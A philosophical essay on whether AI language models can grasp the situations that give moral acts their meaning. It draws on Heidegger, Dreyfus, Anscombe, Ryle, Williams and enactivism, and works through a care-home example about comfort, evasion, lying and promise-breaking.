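# Whether AI systems can grasp the situations that give moral actions their meaning

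## Representation, immersion and the argument that links them

People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice about their marriages, employees and dying parents, and companies let some of these systems send messages, move money and run software with little supervision. Researchers mostly test these systems' moral judgment by giving them written dilemmas and grading the answers. One tradition in philosophy holds that there is a problem before the system gives any answer, because judging morally means responding to a situation from inside it, as someone it concerns, and a computer program is never inside a situation. On this view, the program has a description of the situation and computes over that description.

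A *situation* in this sense includes the circumstances, relationships, practices and history that determine what an act means. Passing someone an envelope of cash can be repaying a loan, giving a wedding present or paying a bribe, even though the physical movement is the same. The dispute is about whether grasping such a situation requires being immersed in it or whether representing it is enough.

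### Representing and being immersed

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides what its owner does. Suppose a woman remembers parking on level three of a multi-storey car park and takes the lift there, but her car is on level four. Her memory stood for the car's position, was wrong about it, and still guided her. The number of rings in a tree's trunk matches its age, but the rings are not representations that the tree has, because they don't guide anything it does.

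*Immersion* is practical involvement in a situation, such that one feels called to respond before describing the situation to oneself. When an old man misses the step getting off a bus, the passenger behind him has a hand under his elbow before thinking "he is falling". The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who did most to turn this idea against AI, used more ordinary examples. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes a classroom where people ignore the chalk dust in the corners, attend to the chalk marks on the blackboard, and feel drawn to open the windows when the room gets too warm. People ordinarily walk out of the room without first perceiving a door and then working out that it is an exit.

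These definitions are compatible. The passenger's hand moved before any description, but some state of the nervous system may well have stood for the old man's position and guided the reach. Dreyfus denies this because he thinks coping at its best involves no representation of any sort. The argument below does not require that much stronger claim.

The AI systems at issue are mostly *language models*, neural networks trained to predict text. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) describes how they work from a philosophical angle. The program cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. In each layer of the network, a step called attention compares a token $i$ with the tokens $j$ before it, gives each pair a score $s_{ij}$, and converts the scores into weights, $\alpha_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})$, that add up to one.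 The token takes in information from the others in proportion to these weights, so an earlier mention of a river can change the numbers for "bank". After many layers, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, at first to make its predictions of existing text more accurate. Most developers then add a stage with *reward*. The system produces answers, human raters or an automated check give each answer a number, and the procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In ordinary use, the network receives no reward and does not change. An *AI agent* is usually the same kind of model run in a loop, where some of its output triggers actions through tools or a body and the results come back as new input.

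### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. What a moral act means depends on its situation.
2. Grasping that situation takes immersion.
3. AI systems only represent situations.
4. So AI systems cannot grasp the situations that give moral acts their meaning.

The argument depends on the word "only" in premise 3. Immersed people may represent situations too, so nothing would follow if the premise were just that AI systems represent them. The premise has to be that AI systems represent situations *without* being immersed in them, and a defender of the argument needs a reason to believe this besides the fact that the systems have numbers inside them. Premise 2 makes immersion necessary for grasping a moral situation but leaves open what else is required.

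"How a situation makes an act the act it is" covers premise 1. "Moral judgment as skilled response" tests premise 2, and so does "Reward and having something at stake", since one version of the premise is that only a being with something to lose can be immersed. "What AI systems represent, and whether humans differ" covers premise 3, as does "Acting in the world and telling which situation one is in" for agents. The conclusion needs two sections of its own, "Picking out what matters morally" and "When an output counts as a moral act", because "cannot grasp" is ambiguous in ways that the history of the argument helps to show.

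### From Heidegger to Dreyfus

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published *Being and Time* in 1927. In its chapter *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein* (Dasein is his word for the kind of being that humans have), he distinguishes two senses of "in". The first is location, as when a bench is in a lecture-room, the room is in a university, the university is in a city, and so on until the bench is in space as a whole. The second is the sense in which a person is in a world, which is roughly how one is in business or in love.

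Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. As *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) explains it, someone who uses a hammer exercises a skill within a web of other equipment, purposes and social roles, and need not have that web in mind as a set of facts. Heidegger calls the hammer in use *ready-to-hand* and the hammer as an object of inspection *present-at-hand*. In Dreyfus's account, Heidegger holds that labelling the inspected object "function: hammering" only adds one more meaningless fact. The label omits the nails, the point of building anything, and the skill. The same objection would apply to a program that described an act in neutral terms and then attached a score for wrongness.

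The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty added an account of the body's role. He thought that what people learn from finding their way around a city changes how the city looks to them, rather than being stored as facts. Dreyfus takes from him the idea that a skilled body moves to reduce a felt tension with its surroundings, and can do so without any picture of the end state. Someone in front of a large painting similarly steps back until the distance is right.

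Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a system which manipulates symbols by formal rules has everything that general intelligence requires. Dreyfus rejected this view while teaching in the 1960s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where others were pursuing it. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million represented facts to supply common sense, and later proposed to organise them in *frames*, data structures for stock situations such as a child's birthday party. Dreyfus replied that "a system of frames isn't in a situation", so it would need a further frame to determine which frame applied (the relevance problem, discussed in "Picking out what matters morally"). Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished a universe, which is a set of related facts, from a world, which they argued no quantity of facts can add up to. A world, such as that of business or the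 theatre, is a body of objects, purposes, skills and practices against which what people do makes sense.

Neural networks do not work by written rules, so this criticism, taken literally, does not apply to them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognised this in 1988 and raised another objection. A network must generalise from its examples to new cases *of the same type*, and the examples alone do not determine what that type is. Suppose a network learns from a thousand bribes that all happened to be in cash, then flags every cash payment. It has generalised, but not as a person would. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that to share the human sense of what goes with what, a network might have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can be harmed. Two decades later Dreyfus still thought so, and he saw no chance of anyone building computer models of human bodies.

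Dreyfus was writing mainly about everyday intelligence (his account of ethical expertise is covered under "Moral judgment as skilled response"), and he says in a note that he is setting aside uniquely human meaning to study the significance that people share with animals. His main example is the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. Freeman recorded activity in the smell centres of their brains and interpreted the patterns as tracking what a smell meant to the animal, given its needs and its past, rather than the chemical itself. If Freeman was right, a rabbit that comes across a carrot is immersed in its situation, yet nobody thinks rabbits make moral judgments. Immersion of this kind could therefore be at most one ingredient of moral understanding.

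The other feature is that Dreyfus expected machines without it to fail. His case against symbolic AI relied heavily on programs that did not work outside their toy settings. Language models do work across a very wide range of settings, and his successors have had to decide how to respond.

### Three meanings of "cannot grasp"

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to approve payments to its contractors, and one of the payments is a bribe. On the *behavioural* reading, "the agent cannot grasp the situation" is a prediction that it will sooner or later approve the bribe, or block an innocent payment, because it misses what a person in the office would notice. On the *understanding* reading, the agent does not understand what is wrong with bribery, even if it stops every bribe and lets every honest payment through. On the *action* reading, nothing the agent does is a moral act. Its blocking the bribe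 is a safeguard working, like a fuse, rather than a refusal to take part in corruption, and any credit or blame goes to the people who installed the agent.

Writers interpret the same pages of Heidegger differently. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the models' confident falsehoods to their lack of a world in Heidegger's sense. Shakeri grants that attention can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules, and asks instead, "What is the machine doing when it performs the task?" He answers that it computes closeness between lists of numbers and cares about nothing. He is not quite consistent, though, because he also writes that a model can be 60 per cent confident in one interpretation and 40 per cent in another, but cannot recognise that some situations demand commitment instead of probabilities. If that inability ever affected what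 a model did, it would be a behavioural failing that researchers could look for.

Durt (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, defends the understanding reading in less Heideggerian terms, arguing that AI handles things that are meaningful to people without necessarily experiencing or understanding them. A self-driving car, for example, must respond correctly to stop signs, but may do so by means quite unlike human recognition. Durt adds that the understanding people find in a machine's answers is often their own contribution. Daniil Koloskov defends the action reading. In *Phenomenology and artificial intelligence*, Gouveia and Morujão (2024) summarise his paper as arguing that people act from existential motives whereas AI operates by efficiency, and so AI cannot take over the doing of anything.

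The readings need to be separated because different evidence bears on each. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that material with no moral bearing on a case shifts the models' judgments about it. Negative distractors made the models choose less moral actions and disapprove more of what others did. This partly supports the behavioural reading. But the paper also notes that trivial features of a situation sway people's moral judgments in psychology experiments. People are immersed if anyone is, so this kind of failure is not by itself a sign that immersion is missing.

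If developers cured the fault completely, the behavioural reading would lose some support, but defenders of the understanding reading could argue as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that good outputs in moral scenarios do not show the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind a moral judgment. It also mentions several studies in which participants gave more credit to the models' moral answers than to answers from people. Both points are what the understanding reading leads one to expect, and the studies are awkward for anyone who holds only the behavioural reading.

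If no behaviour could count against the understanding reading, it is fair to ask what its defenders mean by understanding and how they tell that other people have it. One way to make the question easier to investigate is to ask what an answer is based on. The University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a paper in *Nature* by its philosopher May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others, who think current tests do not prove moral competence and propose a roadmap for better ones. Competence here means reaching appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, so an agent that blocked bribes merely because they came in cash would lack it. A system could pass such tests and still have nothing at stake in the answer, but passing would count against the understanding reading in a way that a high score on dilemmas does not, because it would rule out the simplest explanations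 of the score.

Even a convincing demonstration of understanding would not refute the action reading, because an observer can see precisely what is wrong with a payment and have no part in approving or refusing it. Refuting that reading would require showing that the agent's output is something it *does*, for reasons it could answer for. Acting also doesn't require understanding, since people act badly in situations they have not understood, and those are still their acts.

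The claim that AI systems are not immersed in moral situations is different from the claim that they are not conscious. Readers may confuse the two because much phenomenological writing on AI is about consciousness. Of the eight papers in the special issue that Gouveia and Morujão introduce, six concern consciousness, sentience or subjective experience, and Koloskov's is the only one mainly about action. Consciousness is a matter of whether there is any experience at all, while immersion is a matter of being practically involved. A traveller who sees a funeral from a train window is conscious of it but has no part in it. Similarly, an AI system might turn out to have experiences and still stand outside every situation it advised on, in which case premise 3 would still hold. Proof that AI systems have no experience would not be enough to establish the conclusion either, because one would still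 have to show that grasping a moral situation requires experience, and none of the premises is about that. Phenomenologists, who describe involvement from the first person, may well doubt that anything could be immersed without being conscious, and the definition of immersion does not settle the matter. Whether moral agency needs consciousness is a further question, which belongs in the section "When an output counts as a moral act".

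## How a situation makes an act the act it is

Premise 1 is that the meaning of a moral act depends on its situation. This idea comes from the philosophy of action, and few philosophers reject it. They disagree more about how much of the situation matters and whether anyone could write down everything that does.

### One movement, many descriptions

In the best-known example in *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe asks what a man working a pump is doing. He is filling the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water, and someone has poisoned the source. Party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews live in the house with their families. The poisoner expects better people to take power once the chiefs are dead, and has told the man at the pump everything. As the man pumps, the shadow of his arm on a rockery looks like a face from one position, and the pump clicks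 out a rhythm. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints the passage.

In Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm, pumping, topping up the water supply, poisoning a household and beating out a rhythm. She holds that these are all true descriptions of one action, which is intentional under only some of them. To find out which, we can ask him "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for a reason. If he replies that he didn't know he was making a rhythm, he wasn't making it intentionally. If nobody had told him about the poison, he would still have poisoned the household, but not intentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

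The man's answers also put the descriptions in order. He moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the supply. Each description depends on more of the surroundings than the one before. He could move his arm anywhere, but he can replenish a household's water only if there is a household to supply, and he can bring down a government only in a country that has one. Anscombe adds a check on whether people have the purposes they claim. Someone who accepts that an act won't bring about a result can't be doing it in order to bring about that result.

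People also can't change what they have done by choosing a milder word for it. Anscombe opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. In her pamphlet against the degree, which God and the Good Life also excerpts, she complained that people had started saying "killing" instead of "murder." She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Attacking munitions factories as carefully as possible is not murder, even if some innocent people are certain to die, and even though the number of dead could be the same. But such an attack becomes murder if the attackers are unscrupulous in considering what could happen.

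### Acts that need a practice

For some acts, the right purpose isn't enough. Gilbert Ryle, another Oxford philosopher, imagined two boys whose right eyelids contract in exactly the same way. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz retells the example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) and points out that the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, using a code the group has established, without the others knowing. A third boy might parody the wink, perhaps after rehearsing in front of a mirror. A film of the eyelids would look the same every time. Ryle called a report of the eyelid movements alone a *thin description*, and a report of who is signalling to or mocking whom a *thick description*.

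A boy can contract his eyelid intending to signal and still not wink, if no shared code makes the movement a signal. *A confusion of tongues* (Descombes, 2002) explains this dependence with another of Ryle's examples. An officer cannot order a soldier just to obey. He has to order him to do something specific, such as lower his arms, and the soldier then obeys by lowering them, without adding any further movement. Similarly, a child cannot know what theft is before learning what property is.

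The British philosopher Peter Winch made the point about institutions. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's Double-Edged Idea*, quotes his two conditions for voting. The voter's society must have a parliament and a government that are related in a certain way, and the voter must be aware of how the act bears on which government takes office. A tourist who joins the queue and copies the person in front has not voted, even if the officials count the ballot by mistake. Winch also claimed that all meaningful behaviour follows rules. He softened this claim in a 1990 preface, and Fairhurst (2019) examines its problems in *Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch*. Premise 1 does not need the general claim. Nobody can vote or break a promise without the practices of voting and promising, but a parent can probably soothe a crying baby without any rule that makes the act soothing.

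People in the same situation sometimes apply different practices to the same act. Geertz reports a story he heard in Morocco about events in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Local custom entitled Cohen to several times the value of what he had lost, so he rode out with a sheikh and some armed men and seized the flock of the robbers' tribe. After long talks, he received five hundred sheep in damages. The French, who had officially abolished the custom, accused him of spying for the rebels, put him in prison and took the sheep. Cohen and both Berber groups, the sheikh's and the robbers', thought he had collected what he was owed.

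Each party could be wrong about what the act was. The French had the power to jail Cohen, but that didn't make him a spy. Descombes objects that Geertz obscures this by treating an ethnographer's descriptions as constructions, which leaves nothing for them to be true or false about. On Ryle's account, a thick description adds layers of information about one act, and that information can be wrong. Premise 1 depends on Ryle's account, because if acts had no correct descriptions, there would be nothing about them to grasp or miss.

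Alasdair MacIntyre goes further in *After Virtue* (1981), claiming that the concept of an intelligible action is more basic than the concept of an action. He sees an unintelligible action as a failed attempt at an intelligible one, because calling something an action normally means seeing it as arising from a person's purposes and feelings, in a way that lets others hold that person to account. He imagines himself breaking eggs into a bowl and adding flour and sugar while continuing to lecture on Kant. Each step is deliberate and would be ordinary in a kitchen, but the audience would have no idea what he was doing. In *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, published in First Things, the theologian Stanley Hauerwas considers the conditions for intelligible action to be the centre of MacIntyre's work.

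The claim can be disputed. A tired man who puts his keys in the fridge has surely done something, even though it makes no sense. MacIntyre could answer that we recognise it as an action only because it resembles putting keys where they belong. Anscombe gives that answer some support. She argues that people can sometimes act for no particular reason, but that there would be no intentional action at all if this were the only explanation they could ever give.

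### A question in a care home

Mrs Hobday is eighty-six and has dementia. Most afternoons, at about four, she asks where her husband Ron is. Ron died nine years ago. Carol, a care assistant, says, "He isn't here just now."

The sentence is true as a report of where Ron is. A visitor who had never heard of Ron might glance around the lounge and say the same thing, and she would only be reporting what she saw.

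Suppose the staff used to tell Mrs Hobday that Ron was dead. Each time she heard it as news and wept, and by supper she had forgotten why but was still distressed. Her daughter and the home agreed that the staff should stop. Carol has noticed that Mrs Hobday asks the question when the lounge empties and she is left alone, so Carol sits beside her, says the sentence and asks how she and Ron met. Carol is comforting her. Carol passes Anscombe's check, because if a colleague told her that these words had begun to frighten Mrs Hobday, she would look for others.

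If the history stays the same but Carol's purpose changes, the same sentence can be an evasion. In this version, Carol has six cups of tea to deliver and hates the subject, so she says the sentence over her shoulder on her way past. If a colleague told her that it wouldn't calm Mrs Hobday, she would say it anyway, provided it got her to the kitchen. Mrs Hobday may well feel better afterwards, but Carol has not comforted her in the sense of acting in order to comfort her.

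With a different history, the same sentence would be a lie. Suppose several couples live in the home, and the staff say "he isn't here just now" about a husband who has gone out and will be back for supper. Mrs Hobday's dementia is at an early stage, and she knows what the phrase means. She has found an order of service from a funeral in her drawer, with Ron's name on it, and asks because she wants to know whether he is dead. Carol chooses the phrase because she wants Mrs Hobday to think he is alive. Since they both use it to mean that a husband will be back, Carol has told her something she knows to be false. Without that shared usage, some philosophers would say that Carol had misled her with a true sentence, which is deception but not lying. Whether Carol lied therefore depends on how people in the home use the phrase.

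We can add one conversation to the case where Carol sits down and asks how the couple met. Three years ago, soon after her diagnosis, Mrs Hobday asked Carol to promise that if she ever asked about Ron, Carol would tell her the truth, however much it upset her. Mrs Hobday had watched nurses humour her own mother and hated it. Carol promised. This afternoon her words, tone and purpose are the same as they were in the original case, but she is now breaking a promise as well as comforting Mrs Hobday. Another assistant who had made no promise could say the same words in the same voice without breaking one. If Carol has forgotten the conversation, she breaks her promise unintentionally, as Oedipus unintentionally struck his father.

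People will disagree about whether Carol ought to keep this promise. Some will say that Mrs Hobday made her wishes clear while she could, others that keeping the promise is cruel to the woman who now has to hear the answer. But they agree about what Carol is doing, and anyone who had never heard about the promise would not see anything to disagree about.

### Cruel, tactful, loyal

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams classed *cruelty*, *tact* and *loyalty* as thick concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* summarises his view that such concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether a remark is tactful depends on facts about it, and if it is tactful, that usually gives someone a reason to make it. Thin concepts, such as *good* and *wrong*, express an evaluation but give little idea of what the thing evaluated is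 like. Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz, though a thick description in their sense need not include an evaluation.

A thick concept such as tact is hard to reduce to a neutral description with an attitude attached. Defining tact as withholding an upsetting truth, plus approval, fits Carol comforting Mrs Hobday, but her gentle answer begins to look disloyal once the promise is in the story. The definition also leaves out telling a friend an upsetting truth in private before he hears it in public, which can be very tactful.

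The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out an argument that John McDowell built on this difficulty. If a thick concept could be separated into a neutral description and an attitude, an outsider could learn the description alone. That person could then predict which new remarks insiders would call tactful without any feel for why anyone cares about tact. McDowell thinks this is impossible, so he concludes that the concept can't be separated this way. One explanation is *shapelessness*, the thesis that the things an evaluative word covers have no real similarity that can be identified in neutral terms. People certainly struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of cruelty.

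Philippa Foot argued earlier that some thick words do follow from neutral facts. She claimed that if a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it is inconsistent to deny that it is rude. Critics reply that someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it as lewd, because they reject the sexual morality behind the word. This may not refute Foot, since a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. But it does suggest that the condemnation comes from something other than the facts.

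More recently, Stephan Burton has accepted that the outsider would fail but still separated description from evaluation. On this account, *selfish* means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first", and the context determines which instances count. Taking a benefit for yourself when two other people could each have had as much may not be selfish, but it might be if there were seven. An outsider who knew only that selfishness involves putting oneself first would get cases wrong, so the failure of McDowell's outsider does not prove that description and evaluation are inseparable. Burton's analysis leaves open how anyone tells which features of the context count, and whether they could do so without already understanding selfishness.

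Another possibility is that cruel acts have something factual in common that nobody can state. People recognised water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. If cruelty were like that, a learner might pick up the pattern from enough examples without grasping the outlook behind the word. McDowell can rule this out only if shapelessness holds even for similarities that no speaker knows about, and the example of the imagined outsider supports that only by appeal to intuition.

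Critics of neutral definitions often say that applying a thick concept to new cases requires sharing the outlook behind it. Their argument supports this if sharing means seeing why the thing matters to people for whom it does, but not if it means endorsing the outlook. An atheist who grew up in a devout village can tell which jokes the neighbours will find blasphemous, and Williams himself allowed that a sympathetic observer could follow a community's use of a concept without holding its values. The outsider in the Stanford entry's example cannot enter the outlook even in imagination, so the example does not show that endorsement is necessary. An assistant who thought promises to people with dementia were pointless could still see that Mrs Hobday would feel betrayed.

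### Could a long enough description include everything?

Each version of Carol's answer took a paragraph to describe, and a reader who has never been in that lounge can tell the comfort from the lie. This seems to show that a description can contain whatever distinguishes the two.

The usual reply is that the list has no natural end. If Mrs Hobday released Carol from the promise last spring, Carol is not breaking it. But if she did so on a day when she mistook Carol for her sister, the release may not count, unless she had said the same thing the week before, when she was lucid. Geertz says the complications of winks, fake winks and parodies are logically endless, and he calls the analysis of a culture "intrinsically incomplete".

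This reply needs more than an endless supply of true descriptions. In a dissertation on describing acts, Arthur Ronald Miller starts from the claim that any action has, in principle, infinitely many. Most of them are idle. Carol is four metres from the radiator and younger than the piano, and neither fact affects what she is doing. The better version is about relevance. For any finite list of facts that makes Carol's answer a comfort and nothing worse, there is some further fact that would make it something worse if it were true. One could try to close the list by adding "and nothing else relevant is the case", but to apply that clause one has to know what would be relevant, and the list was supposed to supply that. (The related claim of uncodifiability, about rules for what to do, belongs to "Picking out what matters morally".)

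Even so, the better version shows only that no finite list of facts guarantees the verdict. A doctor can correctly diagnose a broken wrist from an X-ray, although one can always imagine a discovery about the X-ray that would overturn the diagnosis. In the actual case, Mrs Hobday either released Carol from the promise or did not, and the facts that bear on the act might fit on two pages.

People also act on a finite part of the list, so if working from finite information ruled out grasping a situation, nobody could grasp one. Carol has a care plan, a few years' acquaintance with Mrs Hobday and perhaps three seconds in which to answer. She does not go through the promises her colleagues may have made or ask whether the daughter has changed her mind. She will sometimes be wrong about what she is doing as a result, but nobody would say that this makes her unable to grasp situations. After listing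 what goes into a wink, Geertz remarks, "That's all there is to it." On Descombes's reading of Ryle, too, the boy who winks has only one thing to do, contract his eyelid, however many layers a full description of the wink would have.

A defender of the original argument can answer that Carol isn't working from a list. She would notice a change in Mrs Hobday's voice, and if she suddenly remembered the promise, she would see at once that it mattered. The reader of the four versions also brought a great deal to them, including some idea of what it is to be told that one's husband is dead. This answer is plausible, but it is about the person reading the situation, and premise 1 is only about the situation. Premise 1 holds without the endless list, because the promise changes what Carol does whether or not anyone could write down every fact that bears on it. Premise 2 is about what Carol's readiness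 to notice such things consists of, and whether she needs to be immersed to have it.

### What makes an act ethically intelligible

Together, these accounts suggest that an act must meet four conditions before anyone can understand it as a moral act, whether good or bad.

1. The agent does it for a reason, so that "Why?" has an answer under at least one description.
2. Any practices and relationships that the description depends on exist, and the agent knows them well enough to take part.
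3. The reason makes sense given what has happened so far and what the agent is trying to do.
4. The act bears on someone in a way that a concept such as *cruel* or *loyal* could pick out, and the agent can respond when someone asks about it under that description.

A twitch fails the first condition, the tourist at the polling station fails the second, and the lecturer with the eggs fails the third. Someone who pours a glass of water because he is thirsty normally meets the first three, but his act raises no ethical question. The fourth condition does not require the agent to have had the description in mind. If Mrs Hobday's daughter says, "You promised her", Carol can admit it, say that she forgot, or argue that keeping the promise would have been worse. Any of these would respond to the charge, but repeating that Ron really wasn't there would suggest that she had not understood it.

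Carol's lie meets all four conditions as fully as her comfort does. None of the conditions mentions immersion or consciousness, so an opponent of the argument can accept them. The section "When an output counts as a moral act" covers whether anything an AI system produces could meet them.

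## Moral judgment as skilled response

Premise 2 is that grasping a moral situation takes immersion. The most detailed case for it comes from Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an industrial engineer with whom he developed a model of how people acquire skills. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991), they object that moral philosophers study judgments and ignore the many occasions when people simply respond well to one another, as when someone sees a child in danger and grabs the child's hand. They argue that if responding well is a skill, people should learn it in roughly the way they learn other skills, and they acknowledge that their whole argument depends on that assumption.

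### From rules to response

The model has five stages, which the brothers illustrate with driving and chess. A *novice* follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at a set speed, and then stalls a loaded car on a hill because the rule doesn't account for hills or loads. An *advanced beginner* has met enough examples to recognise things that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of a straining engine, and follows looser maxims about them.

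At the third stage, *competence*, there is too much to take into account, so the performer chooses a plan or perspective that makes a few features important and ignores the rest. No rule determines which plan to choose, so the choice feels risky and its result upsets or pleases the performer. A competent driver who comes off a motorway too fast works out whether to brake, and is relieved or shaken afterwards.

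Drivers learn from these feelings, and after enough of them, a *proficient* driver no longer chooses a perspective. On a wet day he senses that he is going too fast, but he still has to decide what to do about it. An *expert* doesn't have to decide even that, and his foot just lifts off the accelerator. The brothers suggest that the expert has gradually sorted situations into finer and finer classes until each class calls for a single response.

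Their moral example is a child who learns never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is (the case comes from Kant), the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. Out of regret, the child adopts a maxim such as "never lie unless the truth could seriously hurt someone", but following it will eventually lead to regret too. With enough experience, the child learns to tell the truth or lie as the situation requires, without consulting a rule or maxim.

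The example skips the middle stages, which the care home from the previous section can illustrate. Suppose Carol arrived with the rule "never lie to residents" and soon added the maxim "don't correct someone who is upset". As a competent assistant, she had to decide each afternoon whether Mrs Hobday's question was a request for information or a sign of loneliness, and she went home miserable when she chose wrongly. Later she heard the loneliness at once and only had to think about what to say. Now she sits down and responds without having to think about that either.

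Drivers learn from skidding and chess players from losing, but ethics has no comparable test of whether someone acted well. Dreyfus admitted that this had bothered him in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996). He answered that people feel regret or satisfaction at what they have done, but need the right sensibility to feel these at the right times. Someone who enjoyed skidding might become a stunt driver but would never learn to drive well by ordinary standards. The people a community already accepts as ethical experts determine which regrets are appropriate. The Dreyfus brothers concede that this is circular, though not viciously so.

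Dreyfus supported the point with a story about videos of people giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Competent viewers mistook other competent performers for experts because those performers followed the same rules they did. Only experts could pick out the experts. But resuscitation can also be judged by whether patients live, and Dreyfus accepted that ethics has no similar outside check. *Dreyfus on expertise* credits the skill model with explaining why experts' authority does not rest entirely on social networks. That advantage is much weaker in ethics, where the approval of other experts is the only test.

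Regret connects the model to premise 2, because learners have to be involved enough to mind how things turn out. Dreyfus cited Patricia Benner's work on nurses, in which those who let themselves care whether a patient died with dignity could become experts, while those who found failure too painful kept their distance, stayed merely competent and tended to burn out. Psychologists disagree about how much experience contributes. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development* contrasts Jonathan Haidt's emphasis on innate factors with Darcia Narvaez's account, which draws on a social and cognitive model of personality. Even if Dreyfus is right about learning, it doesn't follow that someone who has learned the skill must be immersed in a situation to judge it.

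### Kohlberg, Gilligan and moral maturity

Dreyfus and Dreyfus used their model to take sides in a dispute about what moral maturity is. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people by how they reasoned about moral dilemmas. People at the lowest level try to satisfy their needs and avoid punishment, those in the middle conform first to what others do and then to fixed rules, and those at the top derive decisions from universal principles. Men generally scored higher than women on this scale. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas added a further stage, at which people rely on procedures for reaching rational agreement.

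In one dilemma, people must decide whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that would save his wife but that he cannot afford. Kohlberg's highest-scoring men tended to say yes, because the right to life is more basic than the right to property. The psychologist Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) challenged Kohlberg's scoring. In Gilligan's account, a girl called Amy instead thought about how the wife would go on needing her husband, and looked for a solution that kept everyone, including the druggist, in contact with one another. Gilligan distinguished two moral voices, one of justice and one of care, and insisted that neither belongs to one sex.

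Dreyfus and Dreyfus reverse Kohlberg's ranking. On their model, a merely competent performer steps back and applies a principle, while an expert stays with the case and finds out more until one response stands out. They think Gilligan was wrong to look for a principle behind Amy's answer, since experts asked for their principles can offer only banalities, such as wanting to make the world a better place. This is weak evidence, though, because people with no moral insight would say the same things.

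The reversal also establishes less than it seems to. The brothers say that Habermas owes an argument that ethics develops differently from other skills. Yet they grant that anyone who wants to justify an act as *right* has to appeal to universal principles. Chess players have no comparable duty to justify their moves. The brothers' model supports the narrower claim that principled reasoning is not a later and better stage of the skill that Amy shows.

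Amy's answer is also a problem for premise 2. Heinz is fictional, and she knew about him only from a few sentences, like those researchers give to a language model. If her answer is a mature response, then a person can make one from a description, without being involved in the situation it describes. A defender of the premise can reply that Amy drew on what she had learned from real relationships. That is reasonable, but it changes the premise to require only immersion in some situations, not necessarily the one being judged. AI systems could meet that requirement in substance if what people learn from immersion can also be learned second-hand.

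### Judgment as perception

The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela gave a similar account in *Ethical Know-How* (1992), concluding that ethics is "closer to wisdom than to reason". Heijmeskamp borrows one of the book's examples in *Ethical Know-How and the Ethical World* (2017). Friends are talking when a topic comes up that embarrasses one of them, and another changes the subject with a joke. He has a good reason to do so, but he doesn't think it through first.

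Varela added a theory of why anything matters to the person who responds. *Enactivism*, the programme he helped to found, treats cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. Because a living thing has to keep itself alive, some of what it meets is good or bad for it, and it perceives the world in those terms from the start. Heijmeskamp extends this to ethics by arguing that two people make sense of a situation together, each adjusting to the other. A chatbot also adjusts to each reply, so enactivists who want to exclude it have to rely on the claim about staying alive (see "Reward and having something at stake").

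In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026), the philosopher Janna van Grunsven applies enactivism to courts. Van Grunsven uses *moral perception* to mean seeing other people as beings with minds and lives that matter, and responding to them that way. A parent who feels a child shivering wraps the child up, and adjusts again when the child wants to play. This would be hard to explain if perception only delivered neutral information for a separate faculty to evaluate. Van Grunsven instead follows the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that creatures perceive *affordances*, the possibilities for action that things offer them. A hungry person sees an apple as something to grab and eat, and someone who walks in on a person reading sees someone to leave in peace.

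Van Grunsven thinks judges need this kind of perception too. She builds on van Domselaar's *All judges on the couch?*, which draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Meeting a defendant can lead a judge to notice something that the legal categories leave out. Van Grunsven fears that "artificial legal intelligence", meaning AI that assists or replaces lawyers and judges, will displace such encounters. As a precedent, she cites the US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which removed most of federal judges' discretion. The resulting grid was so mechanical that officials had a simple program, ASSYST, to apply it. Keeping a human in charge may not help, because people tend to defer to a machine's answer. And a system that learns from past rulings would keep applying the view of people found in those rulings, whereas human judges change their minds and eventually retire.

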